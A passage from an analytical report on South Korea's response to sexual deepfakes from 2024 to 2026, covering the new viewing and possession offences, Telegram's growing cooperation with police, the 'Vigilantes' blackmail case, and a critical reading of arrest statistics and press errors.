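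The first opposing argument is that viewing is hard to prove. Someone can watch a video on a phone without saving it, and the best record of the viewing may then be on the company's servers abroad. Police will therefore find it much easier to prove possession than viewing, and cautious viewers, who leave no files, will be the hardest to convict. Proving what the viewer knew is also difficult. The legal scholar Jeong Gyeong-hwan, whose 2025 article 백 and 박 discuss, thinks the amended articles are too vague and threaten freedom of expression. He wants the Act to define exploitative material, specify how much editing is enough and whether the victim must be identifiable, and distinguish between the different people who may handle one fake.

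His objection is stronger for viewers than for makers. A man who puts his classmate's face on a naked body knows what he has done, but a viewer has to judge an image that someone else edited. When the picture is a crude joke, reasonable people may disagree about whether it could arouse "sexual desire or shame". Still, vagueness in borderline cases is a reason to define the offence better, and few of the pictures in the Telegram rooms were borderline.

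Because possessing the material is itself a crime, police can seek a warrant to search the devices of people whom nobody suspects of making or sharing anything, and they will see years of private messages and photographs when they do. Some scholars want broader search powers. Ryu Bu-gon, another author in 백 and 박's review, suggested in 2024 that Korea consider "online searches", in which police secretly enter a suspect's device remotely, as German and French law allow for serious crime. The 2024 amendments did not include this. If the legislature adopts online searches, it should be slow to allow them for an offence that a court can punish with a fine.

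The last objection is that the law will make criminals of children. Most of the people police apprehended over sexual deepfakes in 2024 were teenagers, and far more people view them than make them. If the Education Ministry's survey is right, about 85,000 pupils in the four school years it covered had seen one. No sensible system would prosecute them all, and those who saw one by accident have committed no crime.

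The October amendment changed less for fakes of classmates than the objection implies. If such a fake counts as exploitation material, viewing it already carried at least a year in prison under the Youth Protection Act. For pupils, the amendment mostly added liability for watching fakes of teachers, celebrities and other adults, with a lower maximum sentence and the possibility of a fine. The Assembly did not revisit the older, harsher rule on fakes of children.

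Together, these arguments justify punishing a man who pays for a fake or stays in a chat room built to humiliate women he knows. They are much weaker for someone who opens one link on a website and closes it. Article 14-2(4) sets the same penalty range for both, so any difference in treatment depends on the judgment of police and prosecutors.

### The objection from women's groups

Women's organisations had wanted the state to act against fakes, and protesters in Seoul held up posters reading "repeated deepfake sex crimes, the state is an accomplice too". They complained that the autumn's measures treated the crimes as a problem of penalties and technology. EJ Lee of Korea Women's Hot-Line, which supports survivors, told New Lines Magazine that the police and the government were dealing with deepfakes as "an isolated phenomenon". She thought this could produce only temporary solutions, because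 the same contempt for women would be expressed in other ways. According to 백 and 박, the scholar Kim Su-a similarly criticised proposals that treat fakes as a separate type of crime and neglect the inequality behind them.

Prime Minister Han thought teenage boys did not know how serious the crime was. Lee agreed that teenagers treated it as a game, but the activists attributed this to what boys learn online about girls, and wanted schools to teach about gender inequality. They criticised the Education Ministry for not presenting the crisis as one about gender. The ministry declined to answer the magazine's questions on the subject.

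The campaigners are more accurate about who is involved, since the victims are almost all female and the offenders, according to court evidence, male. Lessons that leave this out will seem evasive to girls. It is less certain whether the campaigners' remedy works. Aha!, a Seoul organisation that works with young offenders, tries to teach them about gender and the harm they have caused. It says this reduces reoffending, but no independent comparison supports the claim. The political obstacles were also large. President Yoon had said during his campaign that structural gender inequality no longer existed, and in a 2021 newspaper poll nearly 80 percent of men in their twenties saw themselves as victims of serious gender discrimination.

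The groups also complained that public anger centred on schoolgirls and largely ignored adult women. The support centre's figures for 2024 support their complaint. It helped 829 victims of fakes who were in their twenties and 839 who were under 20.

The new laws addressed the protection of adults more than the public debate did. Minors were already covered by a law against possessing exploitation material, and police could already go undercover in cases involving them. The two largest additions that autumn, the offence of possessing a fake and the extension of undercover work, therefore mainly filled gaps in the protection of adult women, though a scandal about schools gave the Assembly the votes to pass them. The order of the changes still supports the groups' complaint, since a university student whose face appeared in a Telegram room in September 2024 had to wait until the following June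 before a detective could legally enter that room under a false name.

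## 2024 to 2026: Telegram begins to answer requests

An undercover officer can watch a chat room and talk to its members, but identifying them usually requires records that only the company holds. Telegram gave Korean police no such records until the autumn of 2024. In June of that year, a police official said in Asia Business Daily's *Rampant Sexual Exploitation and Drug Crimes on 'Telegram'... User Numbers Actually Increasing* that officers instead searched seized phones for surviving conversations. How much they recovered depended on the phone model and the forensic software, and police needed a suspect before they could use this method. Meanwhile, Telegram's monthly users in Korea had grown by a fifth in three years, to 3 million.

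Telegram did better on deletion, though Korean officials had trouble confirming it. KCSC had been asking it to remove content since 2019. According to Kim in *Telegram deletes 25 deepfake videos at Korea's request*, the company complied without replying, so KCSC staff had to check whether each item was gone. In The Korea Times' *Telegram vows to delete deepfakes targeting Koreans*, however, a team director at the Women's Human Rights Institute, the support centre's parent body, recalled getting no response to any inquiry since April 2018. Both accounts may be accurate if Telegram acted on the regulator's requests but ignored those from the victims' service.

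### Five weeks in 2024

On 24 August 2024 French authorities arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, at an airport outside Paris. They alleged that criminals used the platform to traffic drugs and distribute child sexual abuse material, and that the company refused to help investigators. The list of Korean schools began to spread the next day.

On Monday 2 September, Woo Jong-soo, the chief police investigator, cited the French example and announced that the Seoul police had opened a preliminary inquiry into Telegram itself on suspicion of abetting deepfake sex crimes. A preliminary inquiry is the stage before police formally book a suspect. Officers were also examining eight automated programs that made fakes for Telegram users, according to The Korea Times' *Police launch preliminary investigation into Telegram over deepfake sex crimes*. Korean police had never investigated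 the company before, even after the Nth Room case, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean police launch preliminary probe into Telegram*. Woo conceded that Telegram did not readily give account information to Korean police or American investigators, so his officers hoped for help from France and international bodies.

On Sunday 1 September 2024, KCSC asked Telegram to urgently delete 25 sexual deepfake videos. On Tuesday the company's East Asian branch confirmed by email that it had done so and supplied an address for KCSC's sole use. DW's *South Korea* (2024) reported that the company apologised for "miscommunication". Telegram also claimed to have learned of Korea's difficulties only from the press. This is a just about believable explanation for KCSC's unanswered emails, but it does not explain the company's silence towards the police, who had been trying to trace Telegram users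 since the Nth Room investigation.

Between 3 and 25 September, KCSC asked Telegram to delete 148 videos, and Telegram deleted all of them. Officials then met a senior Telegram representative on 27 and 28 September, the company's first face-to-face meeting with a Korean government agency. Asia Business Daily's *Changed Telegram Meets with Korea Communications Standards Commission* reports that the company promised "zero tolerance", another hotline and regular talks, and extended its promise to drugs, gambling and prostitution. KCSC kept the location and the representative's name secret.

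None of this gave KCSC any offender's name. Lee Dong-soo, the KCSC official in charge of digital sex crime, said that a user's ID and telephone number would have to be obtained through the police. Telegram had changed its rules to allow this just a few days earlier, on 23 September. Under the old privacy policy, it would disclose a user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and phone number only if a court order confirmed that the user was a terror suspect. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) compares this with the new policy, which covers suspects in any crime that violates Telegram's terms of service, provided that the "relevant judicial authorities" issue a valid order and the company finds no reason to object in its own legal review.

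Police say Telegram began cooperating in October 2024. At about the same time, the support centre's director noticed that chat rooms had begun to disappear a day or two after a report, though Telegram still ignored the centre's questions. On 7 November the Korea Communications Commission told Telegram to appoint a youth protection manager, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Durov's arrest or Korean pressure?

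Telegram suddenly became willing to hand over data in other countries as well as Korea, which is the best reason for crediting the French arrest. 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* reports that the company answered 14 American requests for IP addresses or phone numbers in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 over the whole year, which means it answered 886 between October and December. Worldwide, it gave authorities data on 22,777 users in the first quarter of 2025, almost four times as many as a year before, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. A preliminary inquiry in Seoul can't explain an increase in other countries. The support centre's director also attributed the change to the arrest.

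Telegram was already answering police requests before Durov's arrest in August 2024. 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* quotes his figures, which show that the company satisfied 2,461 legal requests from India in the first quarter of that year, 2,151 in the second and 2,380 in the third. For Brazil, the figures were 75, 63 and 65. The Indian requests are unlikely to have all concerned terrorism, so the company was probably already departing from its published policy there. When a Delhi court once ordered it to identify suspects in a copyright case, it submitted phone numbers, IP addresses and email addresses under seal within a week. Telegram could therefore have helped Korean police much earlier, although Korea was not its largest market, as India was, and had no court order.

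Korean pressure better explains what happened to the videos. Telegram confirmed the deletion of the first 25 and opened a channel to KCSC on 3 September, almost three weeks before it rewrote its policy, while the Korean scandal was in newspapers around the world. It is impossible to tell how much the Seoul inquiry contributed, because Telegram apologized the day after Woo's announcement, but KCSC had asked for the deletions the day before the announcement.

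The inquiry appears to have produced no charge against Telegram. Abetting would have been difficult to prove, because prosecutors would have had to show that the company meant to help offenders, not just that it did little to stop them. Within weeks police also had a practical reason not to press the matter, since they had begun to depend on Telegram's help. The government could also impose fines, and in November 2024 it promised to use this power more aggressively. The support centre's director, who had not seen the government hold any platform to account until then, wanted it to act against Telegram, if only as a signal.

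### The ring with 234 victims

Kim Nok-wan, who called himself "Pastor" and led a blackmail ring known as the Vigilantes, was the first person Korean police caught with the help of data from Telegram. Police arrested him in January 2025, about three months after the company began to cooperate, and attributed 234 victims to the ring, according to The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps*. The ring had been active since 2020. The Supreme Court found, in a case against an accomplice, that Kim had read about the Nth Room case in the news early that year and copied its methods.

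The ring looked for people with something to hide. Some were women who had posted revealing pictures of themselves or sought paid dates. Others were men who had tried to enter Telegram rooms for pornography or for fakes of acquaintances. Members collected their targets' personal details and threatened to expose them unless they sent nude photographs or obeyed other orders. The ring produced more than 2,000 sexually exploitative images and videos, and some victims were raped or assaulted in person. The case was mainly about real images made under threat, but the ring found some of its victims through the demand for deepfakes, because a man who had asked to see a fake of a woman he knew was easy to blackmail and unlikely to go to the police.

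Kim gave his accomplices ranks such as "preacher" and "preacher-in-training". Many had begun as his victims. Herald Business' *Acquitted on criminal organization charges* describes a 36-year-old woman whom he drew in by threatening to circulate her photographs. In late 2023 she helped him obtain 87 nude pictures from seven people. She argued that he had coerced her and that she was merely his tool. The appeal court held that she could have protected herself in other ways and treated her as a co-conspirator, and the Supreme Court upheld her five-year sentence.

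The Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim to life in prison in November 2025. By then the number of victims had risen to 261. Ten accomplices received two to four years, the Associated Press reported. The Seoul High Court upheld the life sentence on 29 April 2026. The Supreme Court also upheld it on 10 September, confirming his guilt on 25 counts that included rape, illegal filming and threatening victims with intimate images. If he is ever released, he must wear an electronic monitor for 30 years (The Straits Times' *Life sentence upheld for leader of South Korea’s largest online sex crime* (2026)).

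The courts acquitted him and his accomplices of one charge, organising or joining a criminal group. The judges found too little evidence of an association with a shared criminal purpose, given how the others had become involved, how long they had taken part and how loosely the operation was organised. In the woman's case, the appeal court noted that the participants had themselves been under threat and had carried out tasks for a time. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what each member had personally done, which matters for future cases against members of a room who are there partly under duress.

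Kim's capture is good evidence that account data can help police solve a case after more than four years without success. Other answers from Telegram may help less, because Kim ran a large operation for a long time under one alias, and police had strong reasons to give the case priority. Even so, a single phone number might have spared the journalist in the Seoul National University case most of her undercover work.

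Police soon used Telegram's help in cases about fakes too. In late 2024, police in Daejeon caught two teenagers for making and distributing fakes in a Telegram group, and in January 2025 they began identifying the group's roughly 200 members. In May 2025, the South Gyeongsang police announced that they had apprehended a high school pupil who made and distributed fakes, along with 23 others. The police combined data from Telegram with an undercover operation, according to *Telegram increases cooperation with Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025). Undercover powers for cases with adult victims did not take effect until June, so the police presumably used the older powers for cases with child victims.

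### What the company hands over

Telegram provides account data but not messages. Its policy allows it to disclose a user's IP address and phone number, and Korean police say they have received subscriber details and IP logs. Investigators can use these to get the subscriber's name from a Korean phone or internet company, then seek a warrant to search that person's home and devices. This may fail if the phone number is registered to someone else or the connection was routed through another country.

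The messages and images still have to come from a source other than Telegram, usually the suspect's phone, an undercover officer's recordings or a victim's screenshots. Telegram cannot read messages in its "secret chats" because users' own devices encrypt them. Group rooms do not work this way, but the policy does not commit Telegram to giving investigators their contents either. Police therefore need the forensic work they described in June 2024 as much as before, though Telegram's answers have made it possible to find the phone to examine.

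Telegram's terms of service could also limit its cooperation on the new Korean offence of viewing. They forbid "activities that are recognized as illegal in the majority of countries", with child abuse, drugs, firearms and forged documents among the examples. Distributing fakes of a classmate probably falls under that wording. Watching a fake of an adult is a crime in Korea but not in most countries, so Telegram could decline to identify a member who only watched. There is no report that it has done so, and Korean police have mostly asked about people suspected of more than watching.

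Deleting content is a separate process. KCSC and the support centre report a video or a room, and Telegram can remove it without learning or disclosing who posted it. Most victims want this first, but if a room disappears before anyone has recorded its members, the police may be unable to find out who took part. KCSC's arrangement with the police reduces this risk. Officers enter a case they already know about into a shared system, and KCSC staff on duty around the clock ask Telegram to delete or block the material.

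Telegram's compliance chief, Sandeep Yadav, drew the same distinction before a National Assembly committee on 12 October 2026. He said the company handles requests for user data separately from requests for deletion and has arranged to answer data requests within two to ten hours, according to ZDNet Korea's *구글·텔레그램 "성착취물 차단, 韓당국과 협력 확대"* (2026). In March 2025 the police had said Telegram responded within 24 hours. Yadav also described a 24-hour help desk, direct contact with senior investigators, a representative in Korea and an AI system that looks for exploitation material. 서 (2026), in *제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지*, adds that the company has a team dedicated to Korea.

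These are Telegram's own statements to legislators who were pressing it about the Nth Room case and deepfakes. Two to ten hours is a target for speed, and Yadav didn't say how many requests are refused. He also said that the circulation of exploitation material was falling, but published no measurement. When Schneider tried Telegram's transparency tool in September 2024, it displayed a request to come back in a few days.

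### Ninety-five percent and 58 percent

Police figures show a much higher response rate for Telegram than for foreign messaging services and platforms as a whole. Choi reports that Telegram responded to over 95 percent of Korean police requests between October 2024 and June 2025 and provided more than 1,000 sets of user data. Police presented the broader data at the August 2026 forum where they spoke about young offenders. Jung reports that foreign companies had responded to about 15,466 of 26,697 requests, or 58 percent.

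Newspapers report removal rates and user identification in similar terms, which makes them easy to confuse. In October 2026 Ko Kwang-heon, who chairs KCSC's successor, told the Assembly that large foreign platforms carry out about 90 percent of its correction requests, and that X accounts for most of the rest (서's *X 마약·성매매 게시물 방치* (2026)). This rate covers drug and prostitution posts as well as sexual images, and does not show whether a company identifies its users.

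| Rate | Companies | Request | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 90% | Telegram | user data | up to March 2025 |
| over 95% | Telegram | user data | October 2024 to June 2025 |
| 58% | foreign messaging services and platforms | user data | not given |
| 100% (148 videos) | Telegram | deletion | 3 to 25 September 2024 |
| about 90% | large foreign platforms | deletion or blocking | reported in October 2026 |

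The two data rates are compatible because too few requests go to Telegram to change the general rate much. In March 2025 police estimated that they exchanged about three inquiries and responses a day with the company, which comes to roughly 800 over the nine months to June. The count of more than 1,000 sets of data is of the same order, and one request can cover several accounts. A thousand would be about 4 percent of the 26,697 requests. If that total included all the requests to Telegram and the company answered 95 percent of them, the other companies would have answered about 56 percent of theirs.

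Police gave no dates or list of services for the 58 percent figure, and the missing dates are the larger uncertainty. If the figure includes years before October 2024, Telegram's earlier failure to answer requests is part of the reason it is so low, and the current rate may be higher. If it covers only 2025 and the first half of 2026, more than 11,000 recent requests went unanswered, and police still have a serious problem with companies that attract far less criticism than Telegram. Police also did not break the figure down by crime, so it may include fraud and drug cases in which companies apply different rules.

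A response may contain no useful data, since a company that says it has no record of an account, or that a request breaches its policy, has still responded. Telegram reviews each request against its internal policies and international law, and the police have not published how often it refuses. The 1,000 sets of data are better evidence than the percentage, because they show that a substantial number of replies contained data. The 95 percent response rate may also be inflated, because police had to use Telegram's required format and detectives who expected a refusal may not have sent a request.

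A yearly table for each company showing requests sent, data received and requests refused would resolve most of this uncertainty. Telegram's detailed figures for the United States and India show that it can count its responses to requests by country.

### Where the offenders went

By March 2025, The Korea Times had reported that offenders were beginning to move to other encrypted apps, especially Signal. Three months later, Choi cited experts who warned of a "balloon effect", in which pressure in one place pushes the crime into another. Police were then in talks with other platforms about access to investigative data.

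Neither article gives the number of rooms, users or cases on the other apps. The only Signal user The Korea Times identifies is the former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun, who used it to communicate with people involved in the declaration of martial law in December 2024. Some offenders very likely moved, because offenders have often done so before and the news that Telegram now answers the police was on every portal. The number who moved is unknown, and the decline that Yadav described to the Assembly doesn't reveal it, since it would look the same whether offenders had stopped or had left Telegram.

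The move to other apps may have been limited, at least for the larger rooms. A few men who exchange deepfakes of their colleagues can quickly switch apps. But a room that sells access, or whose operator enjoys having hundreds of strangers watch, needs an app that many people already use, and Telegram has 3 million users in Korea.

If the small circles did move, however, the police have lost more than the numbers indicate. Signal encrypts every conversation end to end, and its operator keeps almost no data about its users, so even full cooperation would yield little. The Korea Times also reports that police have trouble getting help from the operators of other encrypted apps. In these cases, police would again depend entirely on a seized phone, a member willing to talk or an officer inside the chat room, as they did in early 2024.

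### Two treaties

Telegram cooperates under its own policy, which it can withdraw. The police therefore want a firmer legal basis for cooperation, and at the 2026 forum Cho Seung-no, the Seoul cybercrime team leader, urged Korea to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe drew up this treaty in 2001, but non-European countries, including the United States and Japan, have also joined. The Council invited Korea to join in 2023.

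The convention would mainly help with speed. Internet companies delete their logs after a time, and a formal request for evidence through two justice ministries can take longer than that. Members must be able to order a company at short notice to preserve data, and must do so when another member asks, so that the evidence still exists when the formal request arrives. Each member also keeps a contact point open at all hours. These powers apply to electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes the treaty does not mention. A 2022 protocol, open only to members, lets police in one ratifying state request subscriber details directly from a company in another.

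Most of the powers Korea would gain by joining the convention would be more useful against American companies than against Telegram. The United Arab Emirates, where Telegram is based, is not a member, so joining would give Korea no new power over the company. A state can also refuse to help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, which may block requests about people who only watched a deepfake.

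Korean law is the most likely reason for the delay. When the invitation came, Korean criminal procedure gave investigators no general power to order that data be preserved quickly, so the Assembly had to create one before the country could meet the convention's terms. This power lets the state freeze a person's records before a judge has reviewed the evidence. Legislators had good reason to examine it carefully, but three years is a long time to spend on it.

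Choung Wan, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times in March 2025 that a newer United Nations treaty could let authorities request and enforce investigative measures without negotiating with each app. The General Assembly had adopted it in December 2024, and Choung hoped it would take effect in 2025. But states could not sign it until October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

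Its advantage would be that countries outside the Budapest Convention may join it. But Choung's description is generous, because the treaty works between governments. A Korean detective would still ask another state for help, and that state would have to compel the company. For crimes outside its own list, the convention extends cooperation over electronic evidence only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. In Korea, that includes making or distributing a fake of an adult, which carries up to seven years, but not possessing or watching one, which carries up to three.

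Fakes of adults also do not fit easily into the offences that the UN treaty lists. The treaty requires members to act against the sharing of intimate images without consent, but it defines such an image as a recording of something that was private at the time of the recording. A fake made from a graduation photograph records nothing private. Korea would have to rely on the four-year rule for adult victims, and on the treaty's provisions about child sexual abuse material for many younger victims.

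Cho and his colleagues also asked for "Korean desks" in the countries where the main platforms are based, which would not require a treaty. A liaison officer can find out why a company rejected a request and have it corrected the same week. Telegram's record since 2024 suggests that such contact is useful, because much of the change for KCSC in September 2024 came from someone at the company starting to reply to its emails.

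## 2024 to 2026: arrests, prosecutions and sentences

Police apprehended 120 people over deepfakes in the whole of 2023. In 2024 they had already apprehended 267 when a crackdown began on 28 August, according to 설, in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*. By 25 September the total was 387, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024), so police apprehended about as many people in the first four weeks of the crackdown as in all of 2023.

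The police have since published many totals, for overlapping periods and different sets of crimes. The figures for the year to October 2025 come mostly from Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), and Moon adds the number of deepfake suspects detained. The deepfake total for 2026 comes from 조's *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속* (2026). For all digital sex crimes, 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) gives the total for the first half of that year's campaign, and 이데일리's *'아동성착취물 2000개' 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026) gives the total for the whole campaign.

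| Period | Crimes | Reported | Solved | People apprehended | Detained | Apprehended per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Article 14-2 | 180 | – | 120 | – | 10 |
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | deepfakes | 445 | – | 267 | – | 34 |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | deepfakes | – | – | 963 | 59 | 136 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | deepfakes | 1,827 | 1,462 | 1,438 | 72 | 120 |
| January to July 2026 | deepfakes | – | – | 419 | 17 | 60 |
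| November 2023 to October 2024 | all digital sex crimes | 3,270 | 2,273 | 2,406 | – | 201 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | all digital sex crimes | 4,413 | 3,411 | 3,557 | 221 | 296 |
| 17 November 2025 to May 2026 | all digital sex crimes | – | 1,446 | 1,506 | 87 | 251 |
| 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026 | all digital sex crimes | – | 3,267 | 3,430 | – | 299 |

The rows can't be added together, because anyone police caught over a deepfake between November 2024 and March 2025 is counted in two of the deepfake rows and again in the total for all digital sex crimes. The deepfake figures for the year to October 2025 also include 274 offences involving fakes of minors that police classed as exploitation material, but the 2023 row leaves out offences of this kind.

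That year police identified a suspect in 80 percent of deepfake offences, compared with 48 percent in 2023. The rate for other digital sex crimes was 75 percent, calculated by subtracting the deepfake cases from the campaign totals. Deepfake offences had been much harder to solve than other digital sex crimes, but within two years they had become slightly easier.

Much of the improvement must be real, because Telegram began to identify its users in October 2024 and provincial cyber teams took over many of the cases. But the new possession offence also raises the rate, because detectives who find fakes on a phone record an offence and solve it at the same time. According to The Korea Herald (2025), police attributed the rise in arrests partly to the wider law and partly to AI tools that made fakes easier to produce.

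Police detained 5 percent of deepfake suspects in the year to October 2025, compared with 7 percent of the people they apprehended for other digital sex crimes. In 2023, two of the 71 deepfake cases that police referred to prosecutors had a suspect in detention. These low shares are weak evidence of leniency, because judges order detention before trial mainly to stop a suspect from fleeing or destroying evidence. The Juvenile Act also allows them to detain a juvenile only if it is unavoidable. Detentions are concentrated in organised cases. Police detained 59 suspects up to March 2025, including eight of the 15 men in the Inha University group.

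### Mistakes in the press reports

Several newspaper accounts of these figures are wrong, and some of the errors have spread. Jung, reporting on the August 2026 forum, wrote that the 1,553 deepfake offences were 35.2 percent of the digital sex crimes police had "detected". In the release, 1,553 is 35.2 percent of the 4,413 offences reported. Police solved only 3,411, and 1,553 would be 45.5 percent of those.

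According to the same article, 1,761 of the 3,557 people apprehended, or 47.6 percent, were teenagers. But 1,761 is 49.5 percent of 3,557. The percentage is more reliable because the shares that the police gave for the five age groups add up to exactly 100, so the number of teenagers was about 1,693.

The Korea Herald wrote in 2025 that police counted fakes of minors in two categories, but the four categories in the release (deepfakes, exploitation material, illegal filming and other illegal content) add up to exactly the total, 4,413. Police seem to have counted each offence once, then added the 274 fakes of minors to the 1,553 to get a separate total for deepfakes. The paper also printed 61.8 percent as the share of teenagers among deepfake suspects, but its figure of 895 is 62.2 percent of 1,438, a difference too small to matter in practice.

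The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* contains a more misleading error about 2024. It reported that police received 649 deepfake cases from January to November, but they had already received 964 by 25 October. The 649 reports cover only the crackdown, which began on 28 August. The article gives an average of 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown and 6.98 after it started. The first average matches the 445 reports police received in the 240 days before 28 August. At 6.98 a day, 649 reports would take 93 days, which is the time from 28 August to 28 November. The total for the year to 28 November was therefore about 1,094.

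### Did deepfakes become rarer in 2026?

From January to July 2026, police apprehended about 60 people a month over deepfakes, half the rate of the year to October 2025. This drop does not necessarily mean that the crime was declining.

Part of the difference may come from how police counted. 조 first describes the 419 people as apprehended using detection software, then as people apprehended for deepfake crimes. If the total covers only cases in which officers used the software, it doesn't show the overall trend. The second description suggests a full count, but that count may leave out deepfakes of minors that police class as exploitation material. These were 15 percent of deepfake offences in the year to October 2025. If they accounted for the same share of suspects, removing them would lower the earlier rate from 120 people a month to about 102, still far above the later rate of 60.

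The evidence does not suggest that fewer fakes were in circulation. *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that KCSC received 17,378 sexual deepfakes for review between January and August 2026, compared with 15,808 in all of 2025, a 65 percent rise in the monthly average. Many of these items are copies, and a large share probably show celebrities, so the rise does not prove that more people were making fakes, but it makes a sudden halving of the crime hard to believe.

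Over the whole 2026 campaign, police apprehended 299 people a month for digital sex crimes of all kinds, almost the same as the year before. The rate rose from 251 a month in the first half of the campaign to around 350 in the second, so the January to July figure for deepfakes may reflect a slow start. Police priorities may also have changed. They announced that the 2026 campaign would concentrate on deepfakes and generative AI, but by June 장 (2026) reported in *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다* that they had focused on illegal sites with servers abroad and on foreign platforms, where suspects are hard to trace. Such an investigation can take months and end with a few arrests, while a school case often produces several suspects in a week.

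The earlier rate was also unusually high. After August 2024, victims reported fakes that were months or years old, and police reopened or sped up cases against people whom Telegram had shielded. The Inha group had been active since 2022. The 963 suspects up to March 2025 include 54 people from a Seoul case that went back to 2020, evidently the blackmail ring of Kim Nok-wan, whose crimes mostly involved real images. Once police had worked through this backlog, the number of arrests was bound to fall even if the number of new offences stayed the same.

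Victims may also be reporting less now that deepfakes get less publicity. The number of reports in 2026 would show whether they are, but no figure appears to have been published. The rate probably fell mainly because the backlog ended and police priorities changed, though a narrower count may exaggerate the fall. The rate is still six times that of 2023.

### Teenagers, and more adults

Four in five deepfake suspects in 2024 were teenagers. The share then fell steadily.

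| Period | Deepfake suspects | Aged 10 to 19 | Share | Under 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2024 | 573 | 463 | 80.8% | 94 |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 | 669 | 69.5% | 72 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,438 | 895 | 62.2% | – |
| January to August 2025 | about 936 | 556 | 59.4% | – |

The last row comes from The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025), which gives the number of teenagers and their share of the total. The total is calculated from those two figures.

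The number of teenagers police caught still rose, from about 42 a month in the first eleven months of 2024 to about 70 a month in the first eight months of 2025. Teenagers' share of suspects fell because the number aged 20 or over rose faster, from 10 a month to about 47. The October 2024 amendment is a likely reason, because it allowed police, for the first time, to pursue adults who collected fakes or made them for themselves. Police had rarely noticed these people when a case usually began with a pupil who recognised her own face. The later figures also use a broader definition of a deepfake crime, which may have brought in adult collectors of exploitation material.

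Even so, deepfake suspects remain unusually young. In the year to October 2025, teenagers made up about 38 percent of the people apprehended for other digital sex crimes, a figure that excludes the 895 teenagers apprehended in deepfake cases. In deepfake cases, 92 percent of suspects were in their teens or twenties.

The Star's figures also raise the possibility that some teenagers switched from one offence to another. In 2024 police identified 1,372 teenage suspects in crimes involving illegal filming, exploitation material or deepfakes, up from 1,224 the year before. Teenage deepfake suspects rose over the same period from 91 to 548. If the larger totals include all of them, the number of teenagers suspected of the other offences fell from 1,133 to 824. Boys who once used a hidden camera may have found it easier to edit a profile picture. It is just as possible that detectives with a backlog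 of deepfakes spent less time on other cases, so the figures can't settle the matter. (The Star calls the 548 "cases", but they are suspects.)

Police see only the offenders whom victims report and officers identify, which may exaggerate the role of teenagers. A pupil who finds a fake of herself can tell a teacher, and the suspect is often at the same school. An adult whose former boyfriend threatens her with a fake has more reason to keep quiet. In July 2026, 서울신문's *“다시 만나자” 딥페이크 유포·협박… 가해자 43% ‘전 연인’* (2026) described a man who made fakes of his former girlfriend after they separated and involved her acquaintances and employer in his threats. It reported that 42.5 percent of women victims named a former partner as the offender. The figure seems to cover all digital sexual violence, including real images, which a former partner is much more likely to have. In the court judgments that Cho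 Hye-min studied, partners and former partners accounted for only 6.9 percent of deepfake cases. The true share for deepfakes probably lies between the two.

### After the police

The authorities publish much less about case outcomes than about arrests. There appear to be no national figures on how many of the suspects apprehended since August 2024 were indicted, received a suspended indictment or went to juvenile court, or on what sentences and protective dispositions followed. The last count of this kind covers 87 defendants and ends at the end of June 2024, two months before the crackdown began.

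Because of the suspects' ages, much of the outcome depends on prosecutors and juvenile judges. *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives enough detail to sort the 963 people apprehended up to March 2025 by age.

| Age | Suspects | Share | Where the case can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | 72 | 7% | juvenile court only |
| 14 to 19 | 597 | 62% | criminal court, juvenile court (under 19 only) or no charge |
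| 20 or over | 294 | 31% | criminal court or no charge |

Prosecutors had the widest choice in about three-fifths of the cases. Whether a 16-year-old boy gets a criminal record, a course of lectures or nothing depends on their decision, and there are no public statistics on these decisions. Newspapers that compare arrests with prison sentences and conclude that courts are lenient therefore leave out most of what happens in between, as do police who cite arrests as proof of punishment.

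In July 2026 police in Gyeonggi Province finished investigating eight boys who had made and shared sexual deepfakes from everyday photographs of girls at their middle school. They identified ten victims. Police sent the four boys who were at least 14 to prosecutors and the four younger boys to juvenile court, as 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reported. Some boys who did the same thing may have been treated differently only because of their age. All eight may still end up in juvenile court, without a criminal record.

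Courts have begun to see charges under the new possession offence. 대법원 (2026), a Supreme Court judgment of 30 April 2026, lists possession of deepfakes among the charges against one defendant, along with making or distributing fakes, possessing exploitation material and distributing secretly filmed images. Prosecutors probably add the possession charge in most cases after police search a phone for evidence of a more serious crime. The Asia Business Daily noted that the totals for the 2026 campaign include people who only bought, possessed or watched illegal material. The totals don't separate these people from website operators, so nobody outside the police and prosecution service can tell how many people, if any, have faced trial just for watching a deepfake.

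The sentences that newspapers have reported since October 2024 are not a reliable guide to typical sentences under the new law. They range from life for Kim Nok-wan, whose crimes included rape, to three years for the man who copied photographs from school computers in Busan. Reporters choose cases with many victims or an unusual offender, so these sentences are much heavier than average. Many also concern older conduct, because offenders whom police caught in early 2025 had often committed most of their crimes under the old law. The 2025 studies of court judgments also mostly describe the old law.

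### Undercover work

The results of undercover investigations are easier to follow, although the police release only totals. Shin and Lim reported in *Over 1,400 busted as police go undercover in war on deepfake porn* that police had caught more than 1,400 people this way by September 2024. Despite the article's title, deepfakes were probably a minority of these cases, since the total covers all kinds of online sexual exploitation of minors.

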